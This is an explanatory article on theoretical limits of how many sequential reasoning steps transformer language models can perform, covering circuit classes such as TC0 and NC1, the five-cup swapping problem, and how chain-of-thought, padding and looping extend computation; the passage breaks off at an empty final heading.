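# Limits on how many reasoning steps AI models can perform reliably

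## Reasoning steps, circuits and what a limit could mean

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. They produce text in small pieces, performing a fixed amount of sequential computation for each one. Many problems, from tracing a bug through a program to planning a project, seem to need a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Researchers in complexity theory, machine learning and AI safety have therefore asked how long a chain a model can carry out. There may be a limit because a model can do only so much sequential computation before it must write something down, and because any step can go wrong. Whether either of these sets a limit in principle, or only one that better models keep pushing back, depends a good deal on how "step" and "limit" are defined.

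### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part mixes into each position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions, and the feed-forward part then runs the same small calculation at every position separately. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the top layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to pick the next token. One run from the input to the next token is called a forward pass.

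The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation as a composition of functions, one per layer, each applied to the output of the last. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process but adds no layers. The hardware can process all the positions in a layer at the same time, but layer 12 cannot start until layer 11 has finished. A serial step is an operation that needs the result of an earlier one before it can begin, and a forward pass contains almost the same number of serial steps whether the question is easy or hard.

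A model can, however, make many forward passes. It appends the new token to the text and runs again on the lengthened text. If f is the function that takes a text to its next token, then Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the text after k + 1 such rounds as

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)), with f⁰(x) = x,

where the dot means joining one piece of text to the end of another. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes in this way, and then reads back, before it answers.

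Written reasoning matters because of how information moves through a standard transformer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, and can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written token. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence, though each return to the first layer carries only one token. Hidden reasoning, which happens inside the network with no intermediate text, cannot return to earlier layers this way.

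A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, an arrangement known as recurrent depth. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the serial steps per token by k, but that number still has a ceiling as long as the designers cap the number of loops. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's 2026 model Astra may use recurrent depth. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

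### Five cups and n swaps

The shell game is a convenient test case. Five cups stand in a row, someone swaps two at a time, n times, and the player has to say where the cups ended up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a version with balls that begins by swapping 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. If the numbers are read as positions in a row of cups labelled A B C D E, the order becomes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A.

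The task is to compose n permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Only 120 arrangements are possible, so there is never much to remember, and the task is hard only because it is long. Merrill and his co-authors chose it because tracking pieces on a chessboard, variables in a program or possessions in a story has the same structure.

A lone player applies the swaps one at a time, so 1,024 swaps take 1,024 rounds. A team can finish in ten. In the first round, one member works out the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the first two swaps, another does the same for the third and fourth, and so on down the list. That leaves 512 rearrangements, and the team keeps combining neighbouring pairs until one remains. The team performs 1,023 combinations, nearly the same amount of work as the lone player, in about a hundredth of the rounds. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How)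 Do Language Models Track State?*, call this the associative algorithm because it relies on the fact that regrouping the swaps, without changing their order, doesn't change the result.

Total work is the number of operations in a computation. Serial depth, or depth, is the number that must happen one after another, however many helpers are available. For the cups, total work grows in proportion to n under either method, but depth grows with n for the lone player and with the logarithm of n for the team. So a task that a person does in a thousand consecutive steps may have a depth of less than a thousand.

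Tasks that require equal work can also differ in depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy set, because in the hard puzzle each blank depends on the others.

### Circuits and the classes built from them

Complexity theorists use circuits to define depth precisely. A circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate applies a simple rule such as AND, OR or NOT to the bits on its incoming wires, and the answer comes out at the other end. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which corresponds to total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the time the computation would take if every gate had its own processor.

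A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one for each input length n. They require a simple procedure for constructing the circuits, since otherwise a designer could build the answers into them. They also require polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without this size limit, depth would tell us little, because a shallow circuit could replace almost any computation by looking up the answer in a very large table.

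The smallest class that matters here is AC0, the set of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. Finding a marked cup is an example. If one cup is red, the swaps no longer matter. Liu and Lee (2026) note in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that this turns tracking into a search when the game is played on video.

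TC0 keeps the depth constant but adds gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. With these gates a circuit can count, so TC0 contains the game with two cups, which depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

In NC1, circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. The five-cup game belongs to NC1 because the team's method needs a logarithmic number of rounds, and each round is a small, fixed calculation. The game is also NC1-complete, so a TC0 solution to it would yield a TC0 solution to every problem in NC1. The difficulty jumps at five cups because rearrangements of five objects, unlike those of four or fewer, can't be broken down into stages of plain counting.

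L, which stands for logarithmic memory, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough memory to keep track of a few positions in the input. One example is deciding whether any route joins two points in a network of two-way roads.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of n. One example is predicting the nth row of the cellular automaton Rule 110. The automaton is a line of cells, and eight simple rules determine each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours'. Nobody knows a general method much faster than working out the rows in order.

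Each of these classes contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. Almost everyone in the field expects TC0 and NC1 to differ, and any claim that constant-depth circuits cannot solve the five-cup game assumes that they do.

Researchers use the word "serial" inconsistently. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal call the five-cup problem inherently sequential because it is unlikely to have a constant-depth solution. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if the depth needed to solve it grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of n. By their definition, the five-cup problem is parallel and only problems like Rule 110 are inherently serial. The difference is only in vocabulary, but readers can easily mistake a theorem about one kind of problem for a theorem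 about the other.

All five classes describe how the computational resources needed grow as inputs get longer, so none of them gives the number of steps a particular model can perform. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues observe in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that once input length has a maximum, the number of possible inputs is finite and many of the distinctions between the classes disappear. They still treat length as unbounded, partly because the maximum in real models keeps rising.

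The cup game shows that a network's class alone tells us little about how many steps it can handle in practice. Suppose one layer of a network could do one round of the team's method. Twenty layers could then handle about a million swaps. If each layer instead applied one swap, as the lone player does, twenty layers could handle only twenty swaps. Both networks have constant depth and fail on long enough games, but the first would handle any game that a person was likely to type out.

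Measuring the depth of an actual network is a separate exercise. For a standard transformer Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ (number of layers) × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the logarithms round up. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer contributes 82, and doubling the length of the text adds just one more per layer. The unit is a single operation on two numbers, so a depth of several thousand does not mean several thousand swaps, or several thousand thoughts.

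### Four meanings of "limit"

An expressive limit is a limit on what a network could compute with any setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most proofs about transformers concern limits of this kind, and they require the network to be right on every input of every length, which is a strict standard. A network that fails to meet it may still do well in practice. "There might be special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine," the computer scientist Daniel Hsu says in Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*.

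A limit on learning concerns which weights training finds. Good weights may exist that no realistic amount of training reaches. A limit on reliability concerns how often the trained model is right, and it is a matter of degree. A budget limit is the number of tokens the model may use, as set by the user, the developer or the size of the context window (the longest text the model can process).

A model can have one of these limits without having another. Suppose a model must name the final arrangement of the cups without a chain of thought. A single pass of a standard transformer stays within TC0, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, the model cannot be right for games of every length. It may still get every game of eight swaps right, in which case the expressive limit doesn't affect its answers at that length.

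If the model writes out the arrangement after each swap, the expressive obstacle disappears, because each new line requires only one swap. But a model trained on games of up to 20 swaps may have learned a procedure that works only up to 20, which would be a failure of learning.

Another model may have learned the right procedure but still misread one swap in a thousand. It will get the final arrangement right in most games of 50 swaps and almost none of 10,000. After a mistake, correct swaps only turn one wrong arrangement into another, so the final arrangement will be wrong unless a second mistake happens to undo the first. *Debugging code world models* (2026) draws a similar distinction, for models that simulate Python programs, between working out what each line does and following the program's variables over a long run.

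Finally, even a model that never makes a mistake is limited by its context window. If stating a swap takes ten tokens and recording the result takes ten more, a window of 256,000 tokens is full after 12,800 swaps.

These failures can look identical, as a wrong answer or none at all, but they need different remedies. More tokens will help the model that filled its context window, but not the one that learned a rule that works only up to 20.

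### What counts as a step

In the proofs, a step is one token the model writes between the question and the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal let t(n) be the number of steps allowed on an input of length n, and study what the model can compute when t(n) grows like log n, like n or like a power of n. The proofs ignore constant factors, so the number of steps is "linear" whether a model writes two tokens per swap or two hundred. They also assume that the model executes every step exactly.

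In puzzles, a step is one move, but the size of a move varies. Liu and Lee count one swap of two cups as a move. In the code version of the game in *Debugging code world models*, every operation reassigns five variables. Rearranging five objects can require four swaps, so one operation there may be equal to four of Liu and Lee's moves.

In agent work, where a model acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, a step is usually one action and its result. Opening a file counts as one step, and so does rewriting half a program after several thousand tokens of deliberation. Because steps vary so much in size, there is reason to measure agents by their time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

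These counts can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. The number of tokens per swap depends on how the model writes, and a model that can follow three swaps inside one forward pass may write nothing about the first two. The amount of reasoning in an action depends on the tool. For example, an agent can write a ten-line program that follows a million swaps without error. The agent has then taken one or two agent steps and a few hundred steps in the sense used in the proofs, but it has made none of the puzzle's million moves itself.

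Error rates also depend on the unit. An agent that fails on 1% of its actions and writes 1,000 tokens per action averages about one fatal error per 100,000 tokens. The per-token rate makes the same agent sound far more reliable. It is also unrealistic to spread the errors evenly over tokens, because most tokens in a chain of thought could change without harm, while a single wrong digit can ruin the result.

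## What a model can compute in a single pass

A model that must answer immediately has one forward pass to work out the answer, and complexity theorists have proved theorems about which problems a single pass can solve.

### The TC0 theorem

The best-known theorem comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). It applies to any transformer whose number of layers is the same for every input length n and whose vectors and operations each fit in c log n bits, for some constant c. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in uniform TC0, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, where a machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for each n.

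The condition on bits, known as logarithmic precision, is a compromise. Writing down a position in a text of n tokens takes log₂ n bits, so a vector of this size can store any position in the input but not the whole input. Some earlier proofs assumed infinitely precise numbers, which let transformers run any program. Others assumed that attention reads exactly one position, which made the modeled transformers weaker than real ones.

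The proof builds the circuit one layer at a time, mostly out of lookup tables. A function of c log n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a table of all its answers has polynomial size. A circuit of depth 3 can implement this table using a level of NOT gates, then one AND gate for each possible input, then OR gates that assemble the answer. A circuit of depth 3 can therefore compute any operation on one or two vectors, however complicated.

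The sums inside attention need a different treatment because they run over all n positions, and a table for them would be far too large. Threshold gates can add n short numbers in some constant depth s. One layer then needs five stages: score every pair of positions (3), add up the scores at each position (s), divide each score by that total and multiply it by the other position's vector (3), add up the results (s), and run the feed-forward part (3). With 3 more for encoding the input, the total is

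circuit depth = 3 + (number of layers) × (9 + 2s).

The input length n does not appear in the formula, which is the point of the theorem.

The argument depends very little on how attention scores are calculated, so it also covers many variants of the transformer. Hardware can train transformers on huge amounts of text because it processes all positions in a layer at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this parallelism also causes the limit, and they conjecture that any equally parallel design will have a similar one.

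TC0 is still a large class. The same paper constructs a transformer with 2k layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth k if the prompt contains the circuit's description and input. A 100-layer transformer built this way could evaluate any threshold circuit of depth 50 described in its prompt.

### When the numbers have a fixed size

Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of the text's length, which is more restrictive than logarithmic precision. London and Kanade showed in 2025 that if the model also rounds after each addition, the upper bound on what it can compute drops from TC0 to AC0. A running total rounded this way can only count up to a fixed limit. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, for example, 2,048 plus 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding more ones one at a time doesn't change the total.

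If a model were limited to AC0, it could not play the five-cup game perfectly, and proving this would not require any conjecture. Suppose every move swaps either the cups in positions 1 and 2 or those in positions 3 and 4. The cup that starts in position 1 finishes there only if the number of swaps between positions 1 and 2 is even. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether such a count is odd or even for inputs of every length.

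TC0 is still the better description of real models at the input lengths they handle, because a 32-bit number can distinguish about four billion positions, far more than a context window holds. Experimental evidence also supports this. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers to decide whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros. AC0 circuits cannot do this at every length, but the networks learned it and also succeeded on strings longer than those in training.

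### How cups can compute

If TC0 is the upper bound on what a model can compute in a single pass, the five-cup result relies on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. It also relies on David Barrington's 1989 theorem, which shows how a sequence of rearrangements of five objects can simulate an NC1 circuit.

Move A rotates the cups in positions 1, 2 and 3, sending the cup in 1 to 2, the cup in 2 to 3 and the cup in 3 to 1. Move B does the same with positions 3, 4 and 5. If the player performs A, then B, then undoes A, then undoes B, the cups that started in positions 2, 3 and 5 rotate among those positions, and the other two end up where they started. If the player leaves out A and its reversal, B and its reversal cancel and nothing changes. The same happens if the player leaves out B and its reversal. The sequence is therefore an AND gate, because the cups end up rotated only if both A and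 B took place.

Because the result is also a rotation of three cups, it can be used as A or B in a larger sequence. To get NOT, the player adds a reversed rotation at the end, which cancels the rotation if it happened and leaves a reversed one if it didn't. Each level of AND makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit with k levels becomes a sequence of roughly 4ᵏ rotations. In NC1, k grows only with the logarithm of n, so the length of the sequence is polynomial in n. For example, if k = log₂ n, the sequence has about n² rotations.

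Barrington's construction shows that the five-cup game is NC1-complete. The construction fails with four cups or fewer because, after a few levels, the combined moves leave every cup where it started. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites a later result that deciding whether two points in a maze are connected is also at least as hard as any problem in NC1.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but whether TC0 and NC1 are separate seems to have still been open at the start of December. On 25 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) went through that week's results in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. They included a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, but not a separation of TC0 from NC1. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026),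 which listed 40 groups of theoretical computer science results on 7 October, doesn't mention one in the groups' titles either. Altabaa and colleagues still treated the separation as a conjecture in October.

The nearest advance concerns weaker circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no majority gates. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), OpenAI broke a four-decade-old barrier with an explicit function that depth-three circuits of this kind need more than 2^(c√n) gates to compute, for every constant c, once n is large. For threshold circuits, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) noted in June that no lower bound for an explicit problem was known beyond a small constant depth, and that strong bounds were missing even at depth three. A separation would have to hold at every constant depth.

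Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. Aaronson now feels that even a proof of P ≠ NP is near. Lance Fortnow sees no good approach to that problem, because a proof must rule out every efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). Proving that TC0 and NC1 differ presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

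For language models, a proof would only remove the "if" from the statement about five cups.

At least one problem, computing permanents, has been proved to be beyond fixed-depth transformers without relying on any conjecture. If a table of zeros and ones records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. Merrill and Sabharwal mention a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside TC0 under a stricter form of uniformity, and Altabaa and colleagues point to a 2025 proof by David Chiang that places transformers inside that stricter class. Together these proofs rule out a transformer that computes every permanent in one pass. But nobody knows a fast way to compute permanents with any number of serial steps, so we learn little from this result about chains of reasoning.

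### Composing large tables

Composition of functions gives unconditional limits that have more to do with reasoning. Suppose a text lists the mother of each of n people, then the birthplace of each, and finally asks where one person's mother was born. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

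H × (d + 1) × p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of attention heads (separate copies of the attention calculation within a layer), d is the length of the vector each head produces and p is the number of bits per number.

The inequality compares how much information the last position can receive with how much it might need. The tokens that list the birthplaces contribute only d + 1 numbers to each head, d for a weighted sum and one for a total weight. In a one-layer network, that contribution can't depend on who the mother is, so it has to work for every possible mother. Recording one of n birthplaces for each of n people takes n log₂ n bits.

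With 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 5,300 people. It doesn't establish whether one layer is enough for shorter lists.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, extended the idea to any fixed number of layers. For a transformer in which each position receives information only from earlier ones, as in language models, composing L functions with L layers requires vectors whose length grows at least as fast as a positive power of n, the number of tokens, where the power depends on L. With one more layer, exponentially shorter vectors are enough.

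Both composition results measure how much information attention can carry, so they need no conjecture about circuits. They concern problems with a few large tables, as when a model must combine two or three facts from a long document. They don't apply to the cup game, because one rearrangement of five cups takes only about seven bits to record, which attention can easily carry. The game is hard because there are so many rearrangements to combine.

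### What a little more depth buys

Combining swaps in pairs takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 11 for 2,048, so a network needs only a little more depth as the game gets longer. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve every tracking problem with a fixed set of possible states, including the cup game. These transformers can also decide whether a path connects two points in a graph.

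A network with more gates can use fewer rounds, but it needs disproportionately many more gates to do so. Suppose each move can be any of the 120 possible rearrangements, and the network combines several neighbouring moves at a time by looking up the result in a table.

| Moves combined at a time | Rounds for 1,024 moves | Rows in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 5 | about 207 million |
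| 32 | 2 | about 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 1,024 | 1 | about 10²¹²⁹ |

To keep the number of rounds at a constant r as n grows, the network must combine about n^(1/r) moves at a time, which requires a table that grows faster than any power of n. A table of polynomial size can cover about log n moves, so the number of rounds still grows, roughly as log n / log log n. These limits apply to one method, and the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ amounts here to the claim that no better method avoids the growth.

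What a transformer can compute in a single pass depends heavily on how much work each position can do between exchanges of information. One of the seven theories of transformers that Altabaa and colleagues compare treats the positions as separate machines that pass messages and can do unlimited computation between rounds. In that theory, a constant number of rounds is enough to solve every problem in NC1. In the cups example, 32 machines could each work through 32 moves, and another could then combine the 32 results. But the feed-forward part of a transformer layer is only a few operations deep, so a position in a real model can't work through 32 moves one after another within a layer.

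### Padding and loops

Appending blank tokens to a transformer's input adds computation without adding weights, because every layer has more positions to work with. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. The earlier theorem had shown only that fixed-depth transformers can't solve problems outside that class.

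The proof uses the fact that every problem in TC0 can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, with phrases such as "for some position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If the formula has k variables and the input has n tokens, each blank token represents one way of assigning positions to the variables, and nᵏ blanks cover every case. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula at every blank in parallel. For three variables and an input of 1,000 tokens, this takes a billion blanks. Researchers who have tried padding on real models report mixed results.

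Blanks provide room for parallel work but add no serial steps, so they don't help with the five cups if TC0 and NC1 differ. Looping, which means repeating a block of layers, does help because it adds serial steps. The same paper proves that padded transformers that loop a number of times proportional to (log n)ᵏ, for k of at least 1, solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class for threshold circuits whose depth grows like (log n)ᵏ. Even k = 1 is enough to solve every problem in L, including the five cups and the road-network problem.

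The classes for all values of k together make up NC, which contains the problems that Liu and colleagues call parallel. Unless NC equals P, a looped model cannot compute Rule 110 at every length, however large k is. The theorem also requires the number of loops to increase with input length. A model with a fixed number of loops is still limited to TC0.

These two theorems assume an idealised attention that weights the highest-scoring positions equally and ignores all others. Ordinary attention can come close to this at any given length, but the approximation breaks down as texts get longer.

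### From the theorems to real models

The TC0 theorem concerns exact answers to every input in a single pass, and as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, it applies only when the input length n is large enough. It therefore does not show that a language model must write down its reasoning to follow a chain of events. A model that reads back its own output falls outside the formal setup.

The proof doesn't usefully indicate how large n has to be. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. For a text of 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17, so c in the theorem must be about 3,855, and the lookup circuit for a single vector would have more than n³⁸⁵⁵ gates. A circuit that did the arithmetic directly would be far smaller, but the particular network, not the theorem, would determine its size and depth.

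Counting rounds is more informative. A context window of 256,000 tokens holds 25,600 swaps at ten tokens each, and combining them in pairs takes 15 rounds. If each round needed four layers, which is only a guess, a 60-layer transformer would be expressive enough to perfectly play every game that fits in the window, although training might never produce the necessary weights.

Rule 110 has no such known shortcut. A network that computed one row per layer would reach row 60 with 60 layers, and doubling its depth would only get it to row 120. Limited depth therefore constrains problems with no known parallel shortcut much more than it constrains the cups, even though both probably lie outside TC0. Only measurement can determine how many serial steps a current model such as GPT-6 Astra performs in one pass.

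A model can also fail at a task without having reached an expressive limit. Altabaa and colleagues found that the theories were right more often when they predicted that a task would be hard than when they predicted that it would be easy, but models did not always fail for the reason the theory gave. Their small transformers could not fit even the training examples when asked whether a string had an odd or even number of ones. That problem is in TC0, so the TC0 ceiling cannot explain the failure, which Altabaa and colleagues attributed to training.

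Success is also hard to interpret. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested using trained transformers to test conjectures in complexity theory. If a network generalises perfectly to harder instances of a problem than it saw in training, that would hint that the problem belongs to TC0. The cup game shows that this evidence would be weak. A 60-layer network that combined swaps in pairs, using four layers per round, would pass every test up to 32,768 swaps, whether or not a constant-depth method exists.

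## How written reasoning steps extend what a model can compute

When a model writes down a result, the next forward pass takes it as input at the first layer, so every layer can process it further. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A model that writes T tokens runs T forward passes in sequence, and T can grow with the length of the problem, while the number of layers is fixed.

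A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits. The chain can hold much more, because the model can attend to every earlier token as well as the latest one. In the five-cup game, one token is enough to record an arrangement, which takes only about seven bits.

### One written arrangement per swap

Suppose the prompt lists n swaps, and the vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 arrangements of ABCDE. If the swaps are of positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, the model writes ABCDE, CBADE, CBEDA and CDEBA. For each new token, it has to find the next swap in the list and apply it to the latest arrangement.

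Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a fixed transformer can do both. To keep its place, the model must count the arrangements it has written. One attention head takes a plain average over the marker at the start of the text and the arrangements before the latest one, counting the marker as 1 and everything else as 0. When the model is about to apply the kth swap, this average is 1/k. The same average over the part of the prompt before the kth swap is 1/k too, so the swap and the step that applies it have the same label.

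A second head then has to find the swap with the matching label. It can't simply multiply the labels, because the product of 1/k and 1/j is largest when j = 1, whatever k is. The network therefore turns each label x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scales it to length 1, using the normalisation that transformers already contain. The attention score for two labels x and y becomes

(xy + 1) / √((x² + 1)(y² + 1)),

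which equals 1 when the labels match and is smaller when they don't. Once the model has the right swap, the feed-forward part looks up the new arrangement in a table with 120 × 10 = 1,200 rows, one for each arrangement and each possible swap. Neither the table nor the number of layers grows with the length of the game.

The scores come very close together in long games. At the 1,000th swap, the correct score exceeds the next highest by about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The proof still works because it assumes that attention ignores everything except the highest score and that numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. A real model with 16-bit numbers could not distinguish these scores and would need another way to keep track of its position.

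### What different numbers of steps allow

The same idea works for general computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Let TIME(t) be the class of problems that such a machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t, SPACE(t) the class it solves with that much tape, and CoT(t) the class that some transformer solves by writing that many tokens. For inputs of length n, Merrill and Sabharwal proved

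TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), and CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and the t² + n² bound ignores logarithmic factors.

For the first inclusion, the transformer writes one token per machine step. The token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text doesn't include the tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the contents of the cell it needs. It adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

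The upper bounds come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. Computing each of the n + t positions requires looking at all the earlier ones, so the simulation takes roughly (n + t)² small operations. It can save memory by storing only the written tokens and recomputing everything else as needed.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What they allow | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
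| About log n | No known problem that needs them | TC0 |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine does in linear time, including the five cups | Time about n², memory about n |
| About n² | Deciding whether one-way roads lead from one point to another | Time about n⁴, memory about n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P | P |

Merrill and Sabharwal placed chains of logarithmic length within L, and Li and colleagues later lowered the bound to TC0. If each token is one of two symbols, there are only n possible chains of log₂ n tokens. A circuit can list all n chains in advance, check in parallel whether the model would have written each token, and keep the chain that passes. Each check is a single pass through the model, so the circuit has constant depth. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains is a higher power of n, which is still polynomial.

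A logarithmic number of tokens is not enough to solve the five-cup game unless TC0 equals NC1. A logarithmic number of layers is enough, because each layer updates every position in the text at once, while each token adds only one position.

The constructions for linear and polynomial chains assume a slightly unusual transformer. Its attention averages the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, a position can read earlier positions but not itself, and each part of a layer can normalise a selected portion of a vector. The upper bounds don't depend on these choices. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) removed the assumption about attention by proving that transformers with ordinary (softmax) attention can carry out any computation if there is no limit on how many tokens they write. The proof uses transformers to simulate machines whose only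 memory is a few counters. As *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out, such machines can take exponentially more steps than a Turing machine, so the proof doesn't establish what a chain of reasonable length can do. The 2026 paper instead approximates the idealised attention with softmax.

### Whether more steps always help

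A model that writes t tokens can compute at least as much as a Turing machine running for t steps, and at most as much as one running for about t² steps. Because of this gap, it was unclear whether slightly more tokens would ever let a model solve new problems. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in November that they would. For any well-behaved token limit r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with r(n), such as with n^1.01 tokens but not with n.

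Theorists have known since 1965 that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Together with the simulations above, this shows that transformers can solve problems with n⁹ tokens that they cannot solve with n, but it does not show the same for n². To prove that case, suppose that n² tokens solved nothing that n tokens could not. Take any problem that n³ tokens solve, and add blanks to the input until its length is N = n^1.5. Since n³ equals N², N tokens are enough by assumption. A transformer could write the blanks itself and then those N tokens, using about 2n^1.5 in all, which is less than n² for large n. Anything solvable with n³ tokens would then be solvable with n², and therefore with n. Repeating the argument would show that n tokens can solve anything n⁹ tokens can, which contradicts the first result.

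The theorem doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. No token budget of the form n, n² or n¹⁰⁰ is enough for everything that longer chains can do. However, the proof doesn't identify a natural problem that needs the extra tokens, and the method doesn't work for budgets smaller than the input.

### Circuits, arithmetic and equations

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, one for each gate. For example, a circuit might have two input bits, a gate 3 that flips bit 1, and a gate 4 that takes the AND of bit 2 and gate 3's output. The vector that marks position 2 in the text also stores a description of gate 3. At that position, attention fetches bit 1, the feed-forward part flips it, and the model writes the result as token 3. The vector for position 3 describes gate 4, so the next pass fetches bit 2 and token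 3 and writes their AND.

This construction stores the circuit in the position vectors, so every input length has its own network. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is closer to practice in this respect, because one set of weights handles all lengths.

This construction uses one token for each gate in the circuit, so the team's method for 1,024 swaps would take 1,023 tokens even though it is only ten rounds deep. Li and colleagues proved that with wider vectors and logarithmic precision, each token can perform the computation of a whole TC0 circuit rather than a single gate. For example, a model that can follow eight swaps in a single pass needs only 128 tokens for 1,024 swaps.

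They also trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five numbers, but even shallow networks solved the task when they wrote out the steps. Networks that had to predict the same intermediate results during training but couldn't read them back did not solve the task well. The improvement therefore came from reading the results back rather than from the extra information in the training data.

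*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number so that every number is a single token. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answers directly for problems of every length. But a transformer with five layers and vectors of fixed length can write out the full working for an expression, and four layers are enough for equations.

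The model writes out its steps much as a pupil would. It simplifies (2 + 3) × (6 − 4) to 5 × (6 − 4), then 5 × 2, then 10. To solve equations, it eliminates one variable at a time. Writing a full solution to these problems requires a smaller network than giving only the answer.

Copying makes the working long. An expression with 100 operations has 201 symbols, excluding brackets, and each line is two symbols shorter than the one before, so the working totals 10,000 tokens. The construction uses softmax attention and allows the weights to grow with the maximum length, so that attention can single out one token among many. Feng and colleagues extended the result to dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a problem by filling in a table of smaller problems. One such method finds the fewest edits that turn one word into another.

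### How many steps a problem needs

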